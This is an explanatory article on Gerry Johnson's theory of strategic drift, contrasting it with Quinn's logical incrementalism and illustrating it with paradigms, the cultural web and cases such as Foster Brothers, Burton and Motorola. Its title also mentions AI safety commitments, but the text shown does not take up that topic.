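# Strategic drift: how firms that change in small steps lose touch with their environment, and whether AI safety commitments can drift too

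## What is strategic drift, and which view of strategy does it criticise?

Strategic drift occurs when the gap between a firm's strategy and its environment gradually widens while the firm keeps making small changes. Strategy here means the firm's long-term direction: what it sells, to whom, and what it relies on to beat its rivals. The environment is everything outside the firm that affects its success, such as customers, competitors, technology and regulation. The idea comes from Gerry Johnson, then professor of strategic management at Cranfield School of Management in England, who explained it for managers in *Managing Strategic Change* (1992). Johnson argues that the gap can grow for many years and that managers may not notice it until performance falls.

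The supermarket Sainsbury's is an example of strategic drift. According to *Fundamentals of Strategy* (2009), a textbook by Johnson, Scholes and Whittington, it was one of the most successful retailers in the world until the early 1990s. It sold better food than its competitors at reasonable prices, and it kept adding product lines, enlarging its stores and moving into new parts of the country. Meanwhile, the market was gradually changing as its rival Tesco gained share and competitors opened bigger shops, stocked more than food and reorganised their distribution. Sainsbury's managers thought of Tesco as a cheaper shop with inferior goods, and they trusted customers to keep seeing the difference. Each change Sainsbury's made seemed sensible to people who believed in its old formula, but together the changes did not keep pace with the market.

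So Sainsbury's was making changes, a point that shorter definitions of drift can miss. The *Teaching guide* from AQA, an English exam board, defines drift as a strategy that no longer fits its environment, which would also cover a firm that had never changed anything. In Johnson's version, the small changes are part of the problem. Managers can cite them as evidence that the firm is adapting, and some of them improve results for a while.

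### Quinn's case for small steps

Johnson was arguing with a view of how strategy develops that came from James Brian Quinn, a professor at the Tuck School of Business in the United States. In the 1970s much management advice favoured formal long-range planning, in which managers analysed the environment, set objectives, chose the best option and then carried it out. Quinn instead studied how ten major corporations had actually made significant changes of strategy. He published the results in three journal articles, the first in 1977, and then in a book, *Strategies for Change* (1980).

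Quinn found that planning systems rarely produced a large company's overall strategy. Executives built it piece by piece without a master plan, relying a good deal on intuition but analysing some pieces carefully. Their shared view of what made sense shifted slowly in response to their own decisions and outside events.

Quinn thought this process, which a planner would call a mess, was good practice. He called it logical incrementalism: good managers deliberately build strategy in small, tested steps, because they cannot know the future and must win support as they go. Quinn's *Managing Strategic Change*, the last of the three articles, gives the reasons (Johnson's 1992 paper has the same title). An executive who waits before committing the whole firm can decide with better information, and each limited move teaches the firm something about how customers, suppliers or regulators respond.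 The parts of a big decision also have different lead times, so a factory, a new sales force and a bank loan will not all be ready in the same month.

Any important change also meets personal resistance and political pressure inside the firm, and a leader who announces all of it on the first day gives opponents a single target. Moving gradually gives employees time to understand the change and commit to it; otherwise they will carry it out badly. Quinn also expected gradual change to produce better decisions, because it involves the people with the most specific knowledge and those who must do the work, and it keeps the firm from settling too early on the wrong course.

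His advice to executives followed from this. One executive he quotes begins with "general concerns, vaguely felt" and turns an issue over until he reaches a conclusion that makes sense for the company. The executive's work is then to guide events. The journal's summary of the article describes the method as a sort of purposeful "muddling". *Logical incrementalism* (Kippenberger, 1998), a later restatement for managers, describes executives as actively steering actions and events, step by step, towards strategies they are consciously pursuing, while keeping the whole pattern coherent.

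Suppose the head of a petrol lawnmower firm suspects that battery machines may take over. If she follows Quinn, she commissions a market study instead of publishing a ten-year plan. She tries a battery in one small model and asks the dealers to report back. She brings the engine designers into the trial so that they will not fight it later, and she puts off any decision about a battery factory until she has learned something from the trial. She can reverse each step cheaply, and by the time she has to make the expensive decision, she knows more and has more people on her side.

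### Johnson's objection

Johnson agrees with Quinn that firms go through long periods in which one decision builds on another, and that large shifts of direction are infrequent. He also shares Quinn's doubts about formal planning. He thinks it is a useful aid to thinking, but says it leaves out the habits, beliefs and politics that decide what firms do. He disagrees with Quinn about what the pattern of small steps proves.

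Managers often describe their own work in Quinn's terms, but Johnson replies that people do not necessarily follow the methods they espouse. He also argues that coping sensibly with one awkward situation after another differs from building a strategy, because a strategy is a direction that holds over years. If a firm's responses to many separate problems line up in one direction, something must have guided them, because strategies, he writes, "do not arise by pure chance". The guidance need not be a plan, or even conscious. Case research, including Johnson's own, found that managers interpreted events through their experience while they bargained with one another inside the firm. From this he concludes that the guidance most probably comes from beliefs that the managers take for granted.

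He calls the shared core of those beliefs the paradigm. It consists of the assumptions about the firm and its environment that the firm's managers share without discussing them. He uses the term "cultural web" for the surrounding routines, rituals, stories, symbols, controls, structures and power relations that tie the beliefs to everyday work and protect them from challenge.

In a second version of the lawnmower example, the managers have a paradigm. They assume that they are in the engine business and that serious gardeners want power. They regard battery mowers as toys, so they put the battery into the smallest model. They sell it through dealers who live by repairing engines. When it sells poorly, they conclude that gardeners prefer petrol, and they shelve the factory. The board minutes would show the same study, trial, consultation with the engineers and postponement as in the first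 version. In both versions, the steps are small and the managers could honestly say that they were testing the market.

If Quinn is right, the firm gets information from each step and stays reasonably close to its environment. On Johnson's account, though, managers interpret that information through the same beliefs it should test, so the firm can take many careful steps and still fall behind. To tell which was happening, one would have to look at whether managers changed direction after an unwelcome result or only explained it away.

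Johnson's criticism damages Quinn's view less than it first appears to. Johnson says that the incremental pattern can "as readily" be understood in his way, but if so, the pattern is evidence for neither view. He also suggests that logical incrementalism is a rationalisation of processes that have other explanations. This stronger claim needs evidence about how managers interpreted particular events. Johnson's evidence came mainly from one company, and he too relied on what managers told him. Quinn studied how ten corporations achieved significant change, so his sample was less likely to include firms whose small steps had led nowhere. Quinn was also largely describing what able executives do, whereas Johnson was describing what managers tend to do, so both could be right about different firms, or about the same firm in different decades.

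### From thesis to textbook

Johnson developed the idea of strategic drift in the 1980s, from fieldwork in one industry. His doctoral thesis at Aston University, *The Process of Strategic Change* (1984), used long interviews from 1980 and 1983 to trace thirteen years of one company's strategy, and compared them with interviews at two other companies. The book that followed, *Strategic Change and the Management Process* (1987), centres on a case study of the menswear retailer Foster Brothers. *Rethinking incrementalism* (1988) presented the argument to other researchers in the *Strategic Management Journal*, using longitudinal data to rework the notion of incremental strategy. The 1992 paper is a compact restatement for practitioners, and it cites the 1988 article in a note when it introduces the term "strategic drift".

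Most people who know the term learned it in a classroom. *Fundamentals of Strategy* is a short version of *Exploring Corporate Strategy*, which Johnson first wrote with Kevan Scholes. The publisher says more than 800,000 students have used the longer book. The textbooks also spread a diagram, which changed in the process.

Both versions of the graph plot change against time. One line shows the environment changing, and the other shows the firm's strategy changing in small increments but more slowly, so a gap opens between them. Johnson's 1992 version divides the time axis into three modes, while the version by Johnson and colleagues divides it into four phases.

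| 1992 paper | Later textbook | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 1: incremental change | Phase 1: incremental change | The firm changes in small steps; in the textbook version these still match a slow-moving environment |
| (still Mode 1) | Phase 2: strategic drift | The firm goes on taking small steps, and the environment moves further than they do |
| Mode 2: flux | Phase 3: flux | Managers recognise that something is wrong and disagree about what to do; the strategy has no clear direction |
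| Mode 3: radical change | Phase 4: transformational change or death | The firm changes fundamentally or, in the textbook version, may instead fail or lose its independence |

Flux is the period after managers recognise the drift, when the firm changes without a clear direction. Johnson and colleagues mention boardroom rows, senior departures, and rivalry between those who want to rebuild on the firm's old strengths and those who think those strengths are obsolete. Performance has usually fallen already, and the confusion can reduce it further. Transformational change, which the 1992 paper calls radical change, replaces the paradigm.

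The extra phase matters more than the new labels. In the 1992 diagram, drift begins during the period of incremental change, and nothing marks off the harmless part of that period. The textbook puts a phase of healthy incremental change first. It says that a dramatic change of strategy would make no sense while the market is changing only gradually, and that managers may have learned to experiment around a successful formula without straying far from what they do well. Quinn could have agreed with that. The remaining disagreement is over whether managers can tell when phase 1 has ended. The textbook's answer is pessimistic, because a change in the market may look like a fad, customers stay loyal for a time, and cost-cutting can hold up the accounts after the strategy has begun to fail.

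The textbook also changes the model's ending. The 1992 paper says only that radical change will "perhaps" follow flux, while the textbook lists three outcomes: the firm dies, is taken over, or transforms itself. All three have happened to real firms, so the longer list is more realistic, but it also means the model rules out rather little about how a drifting firm will end.

The two lines in the graph illustrate a claim about what tends to happen. They do not plot data, since the axes have no units and Johnson offers no scale for comparing how much a market changes with how much a firm changes. Support for the claim has to come from the histories of actual companies.

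### A gap from the environment, not from a plan

Johnson uses "drift" to mean a gap between a firm's strategy and its environment, not a departure from the firm's plan, as the everyday sense of the word might suggest. A firm that abandons its five-year plan to follow its customers has therefore not drifted in his sense, while one that carries out its plan to the letter may be drifting badly.

Other writers use the phrase in the everyday way. Dopson, Harris and Fitzpatrick (2009), in *Strategic Drift in International Non-Governmental Development Organizations*, report that critics accuse development charities of strategic drift, meaning that the charities continually change direction and their plans are only loosely connected to what they do. This is close to the opposite of the problem with the firms Johnson describes, which change too little. Sammut-Bonnici, in the encyclopedia entry *Strategic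 Drift* (2014), first uses the term in Johnson's sense, a failure to acknowledge and respond to changes in the business environment. She also applies it to mental sluggishness in meeting an organisation's original objectives, which she contrasts with "mission creep", the step-by-step widening of a mission. An organisation can miss its original objectives because it adapted well, so the same history can count as drift in the second sense but not in the first.

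Johnson holds that managers respond to an environment that is largely their own construction. He compares them with supporters of opposing teams who watch the same match and explain the result differently. But if every view of the environment is somebody's construction, it is unclear how to measure the gap between a firm's strategy and its environment. His answer, as far as he gives one, is that outside forces affect performance whatever managers believe about them. For example, losing customers hurts a firm however its managers explain the loss. This answer preserves the concept of drift, but makes drift hard to establish until the results come in.

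Motorola shows how much the two measures of strategy can differ. In 1994, according to Johnson and colleagues, the company had 60 per cent of the American mobile-phone market with its analogue phones. From 1992 to 1995 its sales grew by an average of 27 per cent a year and its net income by 58 per cent. Anyone who had compared the firm with its own intentions in 1995 would have called the strategy a success. But digital phones were coming. Motorola had the technology, but it licensed this to Nokia and Ericsson, collected growing royalties, and launched another analogue phone with a heavy marketing campaign. By 1998 its market share was 34 per cent and it was laying off 20,000 people.

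The case is not a perfect fit, since Motorola's managers could hardly have been unaware of the move to digital. The royalties were rising in their own accounts, and the network operators were pressing them to make digital phones, in conversations that one participant called unfriendly. Staying with analogue looks at least partly like a decision. Johnson allows for this when he says that managers may perceive a change as individuals and still not acknowledge that it is relevant to their own firm's strategy.

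## How do sensible small decisions carry a firm away from its environment?

A manager can know that the market is changing and still help run the firm as though it were not. Johnson traces this to the paradigm, whose assumptions managers use both to interpret events and to decide what to do. Drift comes mostly from using the same assumptions for both, and the rest comes from politics inside the firm.

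### Interpreting events through the paradigm

Managers in the same firm disagree about many things, but they also share assumptions that outsiders may notice more easily, because insiders find them self-evident. A large firm receives more information than anyone can study, including complaints, sales figures, rumours about competitors and consultants' reports. Shared assumptions help managers sort this information quickly and agree on what it means, but managers also tend to explain away whatever contradicts those assumptions. Johnson mentions executive teams that dismiss a competitor's activity or a change in buying habits as an aberration, or play down market research when it casts doubt on established practice.

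Johnson (1989), in *Leadership, Symbolic Action and Strategic Change*, cites the psychological research behind this claim. One source, Kiesler and Sproull (1982), divides the sensing of a problem into noticing a signal, interpreting it and incorporating it. The petrol lawnmower firm described earlier could go wrong at any of these steps. Its managers might not notice battery mowers, because they track sales only through their own dealers. They might notice them but interpret them as toys. Or they might leave the sales forecast unchanged despite an accurate report on battery mowers.

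Johnson draws on the same research to argue that managers discount evidence against their beliefs, overrate the reasons that favour current practice, and mistake coincidence for cause.

A manager is often right to discount a single piece of contrary evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that she is 95 per cent sure the market is stable, and she sees a sign that is twice as likely in a shifting market as in a stable one. She should still be about 90 per cent sure. After five such signs, each independent of the others, she should be only 37 per cent sure. But if she explains away each sign as it arrives and returns to 95 per cent, no number of signs will change her mind. She could defend each judgement separately, but she never adds the signs together.

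Looking at competitors may not correct the mistake. Grinyer and Spender, cited by Johnson, argued that managers across an industry tend to share a "recipe", a set of beliefs about what is realistic and what a given kind of spending will achieve. If every petrol mower firm regards battery mowers as toys, each can take the others' behaviour as confirmation.

### Drawing responses from the paradigm

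Managers' shared experience also includes a stock of familiar responses. Johnson cites Donald Schön, who argued that a practitioner makes sense of an unfamiliar situation by seeing it as something already in his repertoire. A manager who has reversed a fall in sales by cutting prices is likely to see the next fall as a pricing problem. The firm's equipment and routines also suit its past work, so it can usually carry out the familiar response best. This can be a strength, and Johnson accepts that at its best a paradigm contains the distinctive skills that give a firm its advantage over competitors.

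What managers can do also affects what they see. Karl Weick, an organisational theorist whose earlier work Johnson cites, wrote about industrial accidents in *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations* (1988). He argues that people see the events they feel able to do something about. Specialists who can do a few things well look for situations that need those things and miss others. By the same reasoning, managers who lack the means to make a good battery mower have little reason to watch the battery market closely, and because they do not watch it, they do not acquire the means.

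Weick's broader idea, enactment, is that people partly create the environment they then respond to. Their preconceptions guide what they attend to and how they act on it, and their actions often push it towards what they expected. Sales in the lawnmower managers' battery trial really were poor, but partly because of how the managers had designed it. So a paradigm can distort one of Quinn's small experiments before there is any result to interpret.

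Public commitment makes such beliefs harder to give up. Weick argues that people who have freely and publicly chosen an action they cannot reverse look harder for reasons to justify it, and that the justification can become an assumption nobody thinks to question. A chief executive is in this position after telling shareholders that battery mowers are a fad and selling the site for the battery factory.

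Weick's main example is the gas leak at Bhopal in India, a crisis that unfolded much faster than a strategy drifts. He also says that the loop from belief to action and back to belief seldom closes completely, because preconceptions are usually weak, actions novel and memories flawed. Drift that lasts many years therefore needs stronger beliefs than Weick normally expects. Johnson uses the cultural web to argue that firms have such beliefs.

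### How the cultural web protects the paradigm

Johnson had managers describe their own organisations under each element of the web. One group ran a regional newspaper that faced free papers and new competitors. They took for granted that they were "in the newspaper business" and that their paid-for daily would always exist. The table explains each element and gives examples from their description.

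| Element | What it covers | How it supports the paradigm | At the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | What people tell each other about the firm's past | They connect today's problems with old successes and failures, and supply a ready explanation | Scoops, serious errors in print, the defeat of the unions |
| Symbols | Logos, titles, offices, cars, jargon | They are a shorthand for what kind of organisation this is and who matters in it | The presses, the street vendors, the managing director's Jaguar |
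| Rituals and routines | The habitual ways in which people work and treat each other | They make the established way of working feel natural and prepare people to repeat it | Work to deadlines of hours and minutes, long days, set-piece executive meetings |
| Control systems | Budgets, measurements and rewards | They direct attention to what managers already consider important | Targets and budgets aimed at low costs |
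| Organisational structure | Departments and reporting lines | It determines whose ideas reach whom | A strict hierarchy with little communication between departments |
| Power | The people and groups with most influence | It leaves decisions to those most closely associated with the existing beliefs | An autocratic chief executive and a parent company that owned newspapers |

People tend to believe an explanation more readily when it comes as a story, according to research that Johnson cites, and a story saves them from working through a complicated problem again. Managers also learn to rely on familiar routines, so they look for opportunities that those routines can handle. Control systems affect which news managers hear first. If a firm measures its costs every week but asks its readers' opinion once a year, its managers will hear about a cost problem long before they hear that readers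 are bored.

The elements also reinforce one another. Advertising was the newspaper's main source of revenue, and some younger managers suggested that the firm's main purpose was to be an effective advertising medium, but their colleagues set the idea aside. The staff were reminded that they produced news by the presses, deadlines and stories about scoops, and managers who had risen by producing it had little reason to redefine the business.

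Finding a cultural web in a firm does not show that the firm is drifting, because every organisation has stories, symbols and routines, including organisations that adapt well. The evidence is also limited because managers wrote these descriptions under Johnson's headings, at firms that were already in difficulty or facing stronger competition. The web helps to explain why managers find a belief hard to change, but this applies equally to correct and obsolete beliefs, so a researcher needs evidence from outside the web to show that a belief is wrong.

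### What managers do when performance falls

Johnson expects managers under pressure to first try to carry out the existing strategy better, perhaps by tightening controls. If that does not work, they may change the strategy, but in a way that fits the paradigm. For example, one clothing retailer that wanted to be more fashionable ordered cheap copies of boutique designs from the Far East and sold them through its usual low-cost channels. Managers are unlikely to question the paradigm itself until their attempts to rebuild the strategy within it have plainly failed.

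Johnson argues that managers respond in this order because they try to reduce uncertainty by looking for what they already understand. The order can also be sensible, because tighter controls are quick and cheap, and many bad years have ordinary causes such as waste or a late delivery. A firm that rethought its basic beliefs after every poor quarter would struggle to finish anything. But a firm may need two years to be sure that a cost programme has not solved the problem, and another two to judge a new product range, while the environment keeps changing.

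To explain the psychology of this sequence, Johnson uses the distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning from Chris Argyris, who worked with Schön on how organisations learn. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, explains it with a thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Turning the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm is single-loop learning, because it corrects errors without checking whether 68 is the right temperature. Double-loop learning would include that check. Argyris says that most learning in organisations is single-loop, because its purpose is to get the job done within existing policy.

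Tightening controls is a clear case of single-loop learning. A change of strategy within the paradigm is harder to classify, because managers may revise an objective or a policy, which Argyris would count as part of double-loop learning, and still keep the belief behind it. The clothing retailer changed what it sold, but its managers still assumed that success came from buying cheaply and in volume, which on Johnson's account was the assumption causing the trouble.

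Argyris gives an example of how a control system can correct the errors it was built to catch but make a deeper problem harder to see. The top managers of a large newspaper treated one another as rivals, and most insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would cure this. Argyris doubted it but helped them get technical advice. A year after the change, some errors had disappeared, but the more difficult ones were now hidden inside the new financial system. The managers who had most strongly opposed discussing the rivalry admitted that the system had made the rivalry harder to deal with. This is one adviser's account of one firm, and the hidden problem was rivalry, not an outdated strategy.

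Management reports can have a similar effect. Argyris describes management by exception, in which managers set a standard and intervene only when results deviate from it by more than an allowed amount. Senior managers cannot read about every situation, so they rely on summary figures that leave out how the results came about. If managers set the standards years ago for a different market, the firm can meet all of them while customers start to want something else.

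Argyris also distinguishes the theories people say they follow from the theories that guide their behaviour. A management team may sincerely say that it welcomes challenge and still punish anyone who offers it. Johnson, drawing on Argyris and Schön, adds that people find it hard to change the theories they act on, even when they can describe them and see that they should change them. So a workshop in which managers list their assumptions may be useful, but it may not change how they behave.

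Research on threat makes Johnson's sequence more plausible, but it is too uncertain to show that most firms will follow it. *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) argues that a threat to the vital interests of a person, group or organisation narrows attention and concentrates control in fewer hands, and that both changes push people towards the response they have learned best. If so, falling profits would make managers more attached to familiar methods just when those methods need examination. The argument is based on a review of earlier studies, however, and not on new data. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode and Mazzei, 2025) still asks researchers to clarify which threats produce rigid responses, and under what conditions.

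### Why the drift continues

Familiar responses often work for a while, because the firm is good at them. A cost programme raises this year's profit, or a price cut brings back some customers. Johnson says that such gains seem to justify the actions that produced them. Managers can then point to the gains as evidence that the old approach still works, although they show only that the firm had some waste to remove or some customers who cared about price. Sammut-Bonnici is more pessimistic and says that cost-cutting after a decline further damages long-term performance, but that will depend on what the firm cuts.

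Managers also have personal reasons to defend the paradigm. If a retailer believes that it succeeds through skilful buying, its buyers are important people, and putting customer service first would make them less important. Johnson argues that an analyst who presents market data as neutral information may therefore meet a political response instead of an intellectual one. At one consultancy, senior partners resisted a revised strategy that seemed to threaten the partnership structure. Drawing partly on research by Andrew Pettigrew, Johnson lists methods that such groups use, such as denying the competence of people who propose new ideas, withholding information and controlling recruitment. Some of those who resist may understand the market, and may resist because they also understand what a change would do to them.

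Managers can also defend the strategy by pointing to the firm's constant small changes. If a director complains that the strategy is out of date, they can cite the new product lines, the refitted shops and last year's reorganisation, whether or not these bring the firm closer to what customers want.

### A widening gap in numbers

As an invented example, suppose we could measure changes in the environment and in the firm's strategy in the same units. The environment moves 2 units a year for three years, then 4, 6 and 8 units in the next three. The firm can move at most 3 units a year within its paradigm. The gap at the end of each year is the previous year's gap plus the environment's movement minus the firm's.

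Suppose also that the firm earns £20 million a year when there is no gap, and £1 million less for each unit of gap. In year 5 its managers make a short-term gain by tightening controls, which saves £5 million. In year 6 the total annual saving rises to £7 million.

| Year | Environment moves | Firm moves | Gap at year end | Profit (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
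| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 19 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 21 |
| 6 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 18 |

From year 4 the firm changes by 3 units a year instead of 2, so managers who say it is changing faster than ever are right. The gap still grows to 9 because the environment has sped up more. Profit is misleading too. It dips in year 4, the managers tighten controls, and in year 5 the firm makes its highest profit of the six years while the gap quadruples. Anyone judging by the accounts would conclude that the controls had solved the problem. By the time profit falls to 18, the firm would need three years at its top speed to close the gap, even if the environment stopped changing.

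The limit of 3 units a year could have either of two causes, which would call for different remedies. The first is that the firm cannot change any faster. Factories take time to build and staff take time to retrain, so managers might measure the gap exactly and still be unable to close it. Foresight would help only partly. If managers had known what was coming and moved 3 units every year from the start, the firm would have been ahead of the market for four years, which has its own disadvantages, and would still have ended year 6 with a gap of 6.

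The other possible cause is a failure to see the gap. Suppose the same firm could move 8 units a year, but its managers dismiss any market movement beyond the first 3 units each year as a fad. The firm would still move 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 units, and every figure in the table would be the same, but its managers would believe the gap was zero. If they had recognised that all of the market's movement was real, they could have moved 4, 6 and 8 units in the last three years and had no gap.

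In a simulation of how top managers guide new initiatives inside a firm, Mollona models the two delays separately, as the time it takes to adapt expectations about the core business and the time it takes to react once expectations have changed. A firm can be quick at one and slow at the other. More money or spare factory space would mainly shorten the second delay, and would do little for managers who see no need to react.

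Johnson's theory is about managers' failure to see the gap between the firm and its environment. In his account, a firm is limited mainly by what its managers can regard as a sensible move, and only secondarily by how fast it can build or retrain. If managers understood the gap but lacked the money to close it, the lines on his graph would still diverge, but the paradigm would not explain why.

However, the theory itself implies a limit on how fast firms can change, because resistance and routine can hold back people who see the need. Johnson reports that even when managers at the clothing retailer recognised intellectually how its culture constrained them, the culture's politics, rituals and controls still worked against questioning and significant change. So "failure to see" has to mean that managers as a group don't accept the gap as a reason to act, even if some of them noticed it years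 earlier. Researchers can't tell from sales and profit figures whether this happened, but they might be able to tell from how managers treated colleagues who disagreed.

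## What did Johnson see in the firms he studied?

Managers at Foster Brothers, the menswear chain at the centre of Johnson's 1987 book, described staff who had absorbed the company's way of doing things as "Fosterized". According to Johnson, new employees learned that way through an induction programme and through stories about the company's past heroes and about dissenters whom "the mafia" had got rid of. Anyone who doubted the strategy would therefore have heard what happened to earlier dissenters. The company also insisted on its own methods of dressing windows and promoting clothes, and staff had to address the chief executive with deference.

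### Foster Brothers in its successful years

Kathryn Morrison's *Foster Brothers* (Building Our Past, 2021) traces the history of a chain that sold cheap ready-made clothes to men and boys on low incomes. The business moved to Birmingham in 1884 and had 146 branches by 1939. Much of its growth came from taking over other chains. British factories made 80 per cent of its clothing in 1968 but 45 per cent in 1973, because the company was importing more from Hong Kong and other countries. The share from its own factories fell from 40 to 13 per cent over the same five years.

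In Johnson's account, the company's culture was rooted in the assumption that buying expertise drove success. This was a reasonable belief for a firm that had largely stopped making clothes and now had to find them cheaply abroad. Managers also assumed that their customer was an uncritical "working lad", which gave them little reason to ask what he would prefer. They called the clothes they sold him "yobos uniforms", from the British slang for a rough young man.

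The stock-control system would not have prompted the question either. Building Our Past explains that shop staff removed the tag from each garment they sold and returned it to the head office that opened in 1968, where a computer kept track of stock. Such a system records what customers buy from the range that the firm's buyers have already selected, but not the young men who look in the window and walk on.

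Foster Brothers kept expanding into new kinds of shops. It tried a small chain of fashion boutiques in the late 1960s, bought a childrenswear chain in 1973, added shops selling cosmetics in 1978 and took over Millets, a seller of leisurewear and camping equipment, in 1982. These were mostly separate chains, so the company could add them without changing how its menswear buyers worked. The company's profits fell dramatically in the early 1980s, after a highly successful decade.

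### The failed move into fashion

In his 1992 paper, Johnson describes an unnamed menswear retailer that looks very much like Foster Brothers. It too prospered in the 1970s and suffered in the early 1980s, sold to "the working lad", and had a "Mafia" that drove people out. Johnson does not say they are the same company, but they are too alike for the retailer to count as a second, independent case. The 1992 account is useful mainly because it gives more detail about how the managers responded.

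The paper also attributes the retailer's earlier success to the troubles of the menswear tailors, who were struggling to adjust their own strategies while its low prices suited a large group of customers. Its good results in the 1970s could therefore have come from skilful buying, weak competitors or both. The managers credited buying, but they could not tell which it was while the competitors stayed weak. When rival retailers recovered in the early 1980s, the retailer's performance suffered badly.

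The firm's first attempt at fashion was the batch of cheap Far Eastern copies mentioned earlier, with which it hoped to undercut its competitors. It didn't change the atmosphere of the shops, the service, the basic quality of the range or the way managers at head office behaved, because the managers saw shops as places to dispose of whatever the buyers had bought. As they put it, "We sell what we buy." When they noticed that fashion was selling, they gave the job to the buying department, which they trusted most.

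Two things might have corrected them. One was market research. The retailer had it, but the managers reinterpreted the reports until they agreed with the company's assumptions about how to trade. This is the case study's most direct evidence for Johnson's theory, but also the hardest to check, because the 1992 paper does not compare any report with the managers' reading of it. Experienced retailers are sometimes right to distrust a survey, so the managers may have had good reasons for some of their reinterpretations.

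The company also hired outsiders to bring about change, but they did not last long. The managers wrote that outsiders "serve an apprenticeship until they conform", and described the rule for disagreement as "you can challenge provided I feel comfortable". The company promoted people only within their own functions, so a buyer could rise a long way without ever having run a shop.

### What changed behaviour at Foster Brothers

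Those who wanted change at Foster Brothers began with rational argument and analysed evidence, which achieved little. Johnson attributes the limited progress they made largely to symbolic acts by a few people. A consultant who worked with them insisted on calling the chief executive by his first name and publicly snubbed the powerful buying executives. The group opened new shops that looked substantially different and ran them through a separate organisational structure. Stories that magnified the new shops' success then spread through the rest of the chain.

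Staff also had to wear first-name badges. When the badges did not change enough, the company required staff to wear clothes from the new shops. One executive later said that staff now had to "wear" the new strategy, and that he and his colleagues had not realised how significant this would be. A shop assistant could sit through a presentation about fashion and go back to work as before, but he could not easily treat the change as head office's business while serving customers in the new clothes. After that, stories circulated about senior sceptics who had been converted, and some of the strongest opponents left.

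The sequence is persuasive, but it does not isolate the effect of the symbols. The new shops had their own management, so people who might have obstructed them had no control over them. The shops also seem to have done well, and good sales can persuade sceptics on their own. The departures removed opposition directly. Johnson may be right that the clothes mattered more to staff than any written plan did, but they came as part of a change that also shifted power and money.

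The company's later history does not show whether the change would have lasted. Building Our Past records that Foster Brothers had just refurbished its 400 menswear shops in 1985 when another retail group, Ward White, made an unsolicited bid for it. Sears, a third group, then bought the company for £113 million. Sears's menswear division did not thrive, and around 1992 Sears sold Foster's and another chain together to their managers for £1. The two prices are not comparable because Sears kept the childrenswear shops, Millets and the valuable property. Foster Menswear went into administration in 1998, after failing to move from 1980s-style denim to sportswear.

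That ending is poor evidence about the beliefs of the managers Johnson met, although it looks like the old problem again. It came thirteen years after the Sears takeover and after the company had changed hands again, and former employees who commented on Morrison's history tend to blame the new owners.

### Burton and its factory

Burton, a much larger menswear business that made its own suits, was in trouble by the mid-1970s. Its chief executive, Sir Ralph Halpern, decided that its factory, Hudson Mills, had to close. Johnson quotes him describing it as "a feudal castle", where members of the Burton family turned up to perform the rites and grant employment. The workers had a canteen, a medical man on site, billiards and a bowling green, and Halpern thought all this was meant to show that the company could protect them.

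A chief executive could have justified the closure simply as a way to shed surplus capacity. Johnson argues that employees saw it as the end of the old Burton, because the factory had come to stand for the company itself.

Burton and Foster Brothers were in the same trade, but Burton's people believed in manufacturing and Foster Brothers' people believed in buying. Halpern attacked manufacturing at Burton. The managers of the retailer in Johnson's 1992 paper instead tried to deliver the new strategy through the activity their people believed in, and got cheap copies.

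The contrast is about how companies respond to drift rather than how they avoid it, since Burton was already ailing when Halpern acted. It also depends heavily on Halpern's own colourful account. Closing a factory saves money whatever it symbolises, so at Burton, as at Foster Brothers, the symbolic and practical effects came together and are hard to separate.

The two stories may be connected. Burton was presumably one of the tailors whose difficulties helped the cheaper retailer in the 1970s. If so, Burton's recovery was part of the market change that exposed the retailer's weakness a few years later.

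### The three culture audits

In the 1992 paper, Johnson discusses the retailer alongside a consultancy and the regional newspaper described earlier. He calls the managers' descriptions of their own cultural webs "culture audits".

| Organisation | Paradigm | Changed environment | Blocked response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menswear retailer | Retailing means buying cheaply and in volume for working lads | Rival retailers recovered in the early 1980s | The move into fashion shrank to cheap copies, and the outsiders hired to lead it left |
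| Consultancy partnership | The firm is the biggest, the best and the safest, and can do any job | Competitors concentrated on narrower markets | Some senior partners resisted a revised strategy |
| Regional newspaper | The firm is in the newspaper business, and its paid-for daily will always exist | Free papers and new competitors arrived, and a changing population was less loyal | Managers set aside the idea that the business was mainly an advertising medium |

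The consultancy belonged to an accountancy firm, and many of its partners were chartered accountants. They supervised assignments closely, had reports written and rewritten, and signed everything that went to a client. This made the service reliable, and it avoided risk. The firm also monitored how much of its consultants' time it was using, which gave partners a reason to accept any job that would keep people busy. By the late 1980s some new senior partners thought the consultancy lacked focus. But narrowing its focus would have meant turning work away, and the firm believed every job was worth doing.

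At the newspaper, the threat was partly still to come. The company had long dominated its area with an evening paper, but Johnson thought it needed to rethink its competitive strategy soon and its whole direction later, as the public gained other media. Its managers were used to deadlines a few hours away, and little in their working day required them to think about readers' habits in ten years' time.

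Johnson reports a fall in performance only at the retailer. At the consultancy, the evidence of a gap is the opinion of the new senior partners, and the colleagues who resisted them presumably disagreed. A broad, cautious service might have been a good strategy for a firm attached to an auditor. The newspaper faced real competitors, but Johnson reports no loss of profit or readers. The consultancy and newspaper audits show shared beliefs and established interests getting in the way of a proposal, which is an important part of his theory, but they do not show that either company had drifted.

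Because managers drew up the audits themselves, they could include jokes, grievances and unwritten rules that an outsider might take months to hear. But they also had a stake in what they were describing. The retailer's managers did their audit in the mid to late 1980s, after profits had fallen, and some of the company stories they listed partly blamed its problems on recent "villainous" leaders. The audit records what the managers believed by then, and their beliefs in 1975 may have been different.

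The retailer's list also includes a note that the managers had left out shop atmosphere and service. The omission is revealing if one already thinks these were what the company lacked, but a successful discount chain might leave them out too.

### One case, told several times

Johnson's doctoral research was more thorough than the audits. He quoted at length from the interviews at three companies described earlier, and also drew on a history of their industry. The company whose strategy he traced over thirteen years was very probably Foster Brothers, since the book that followed centres on it. His 1988 article probably draws on the same research, because a library catalogue files it under clothing and Great Britain.

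Most of the evidence in the thesis, the book, the 1988 article and the two later papers probably comes from a single company, so someone who reads all five may overestimate how much evidence there is.

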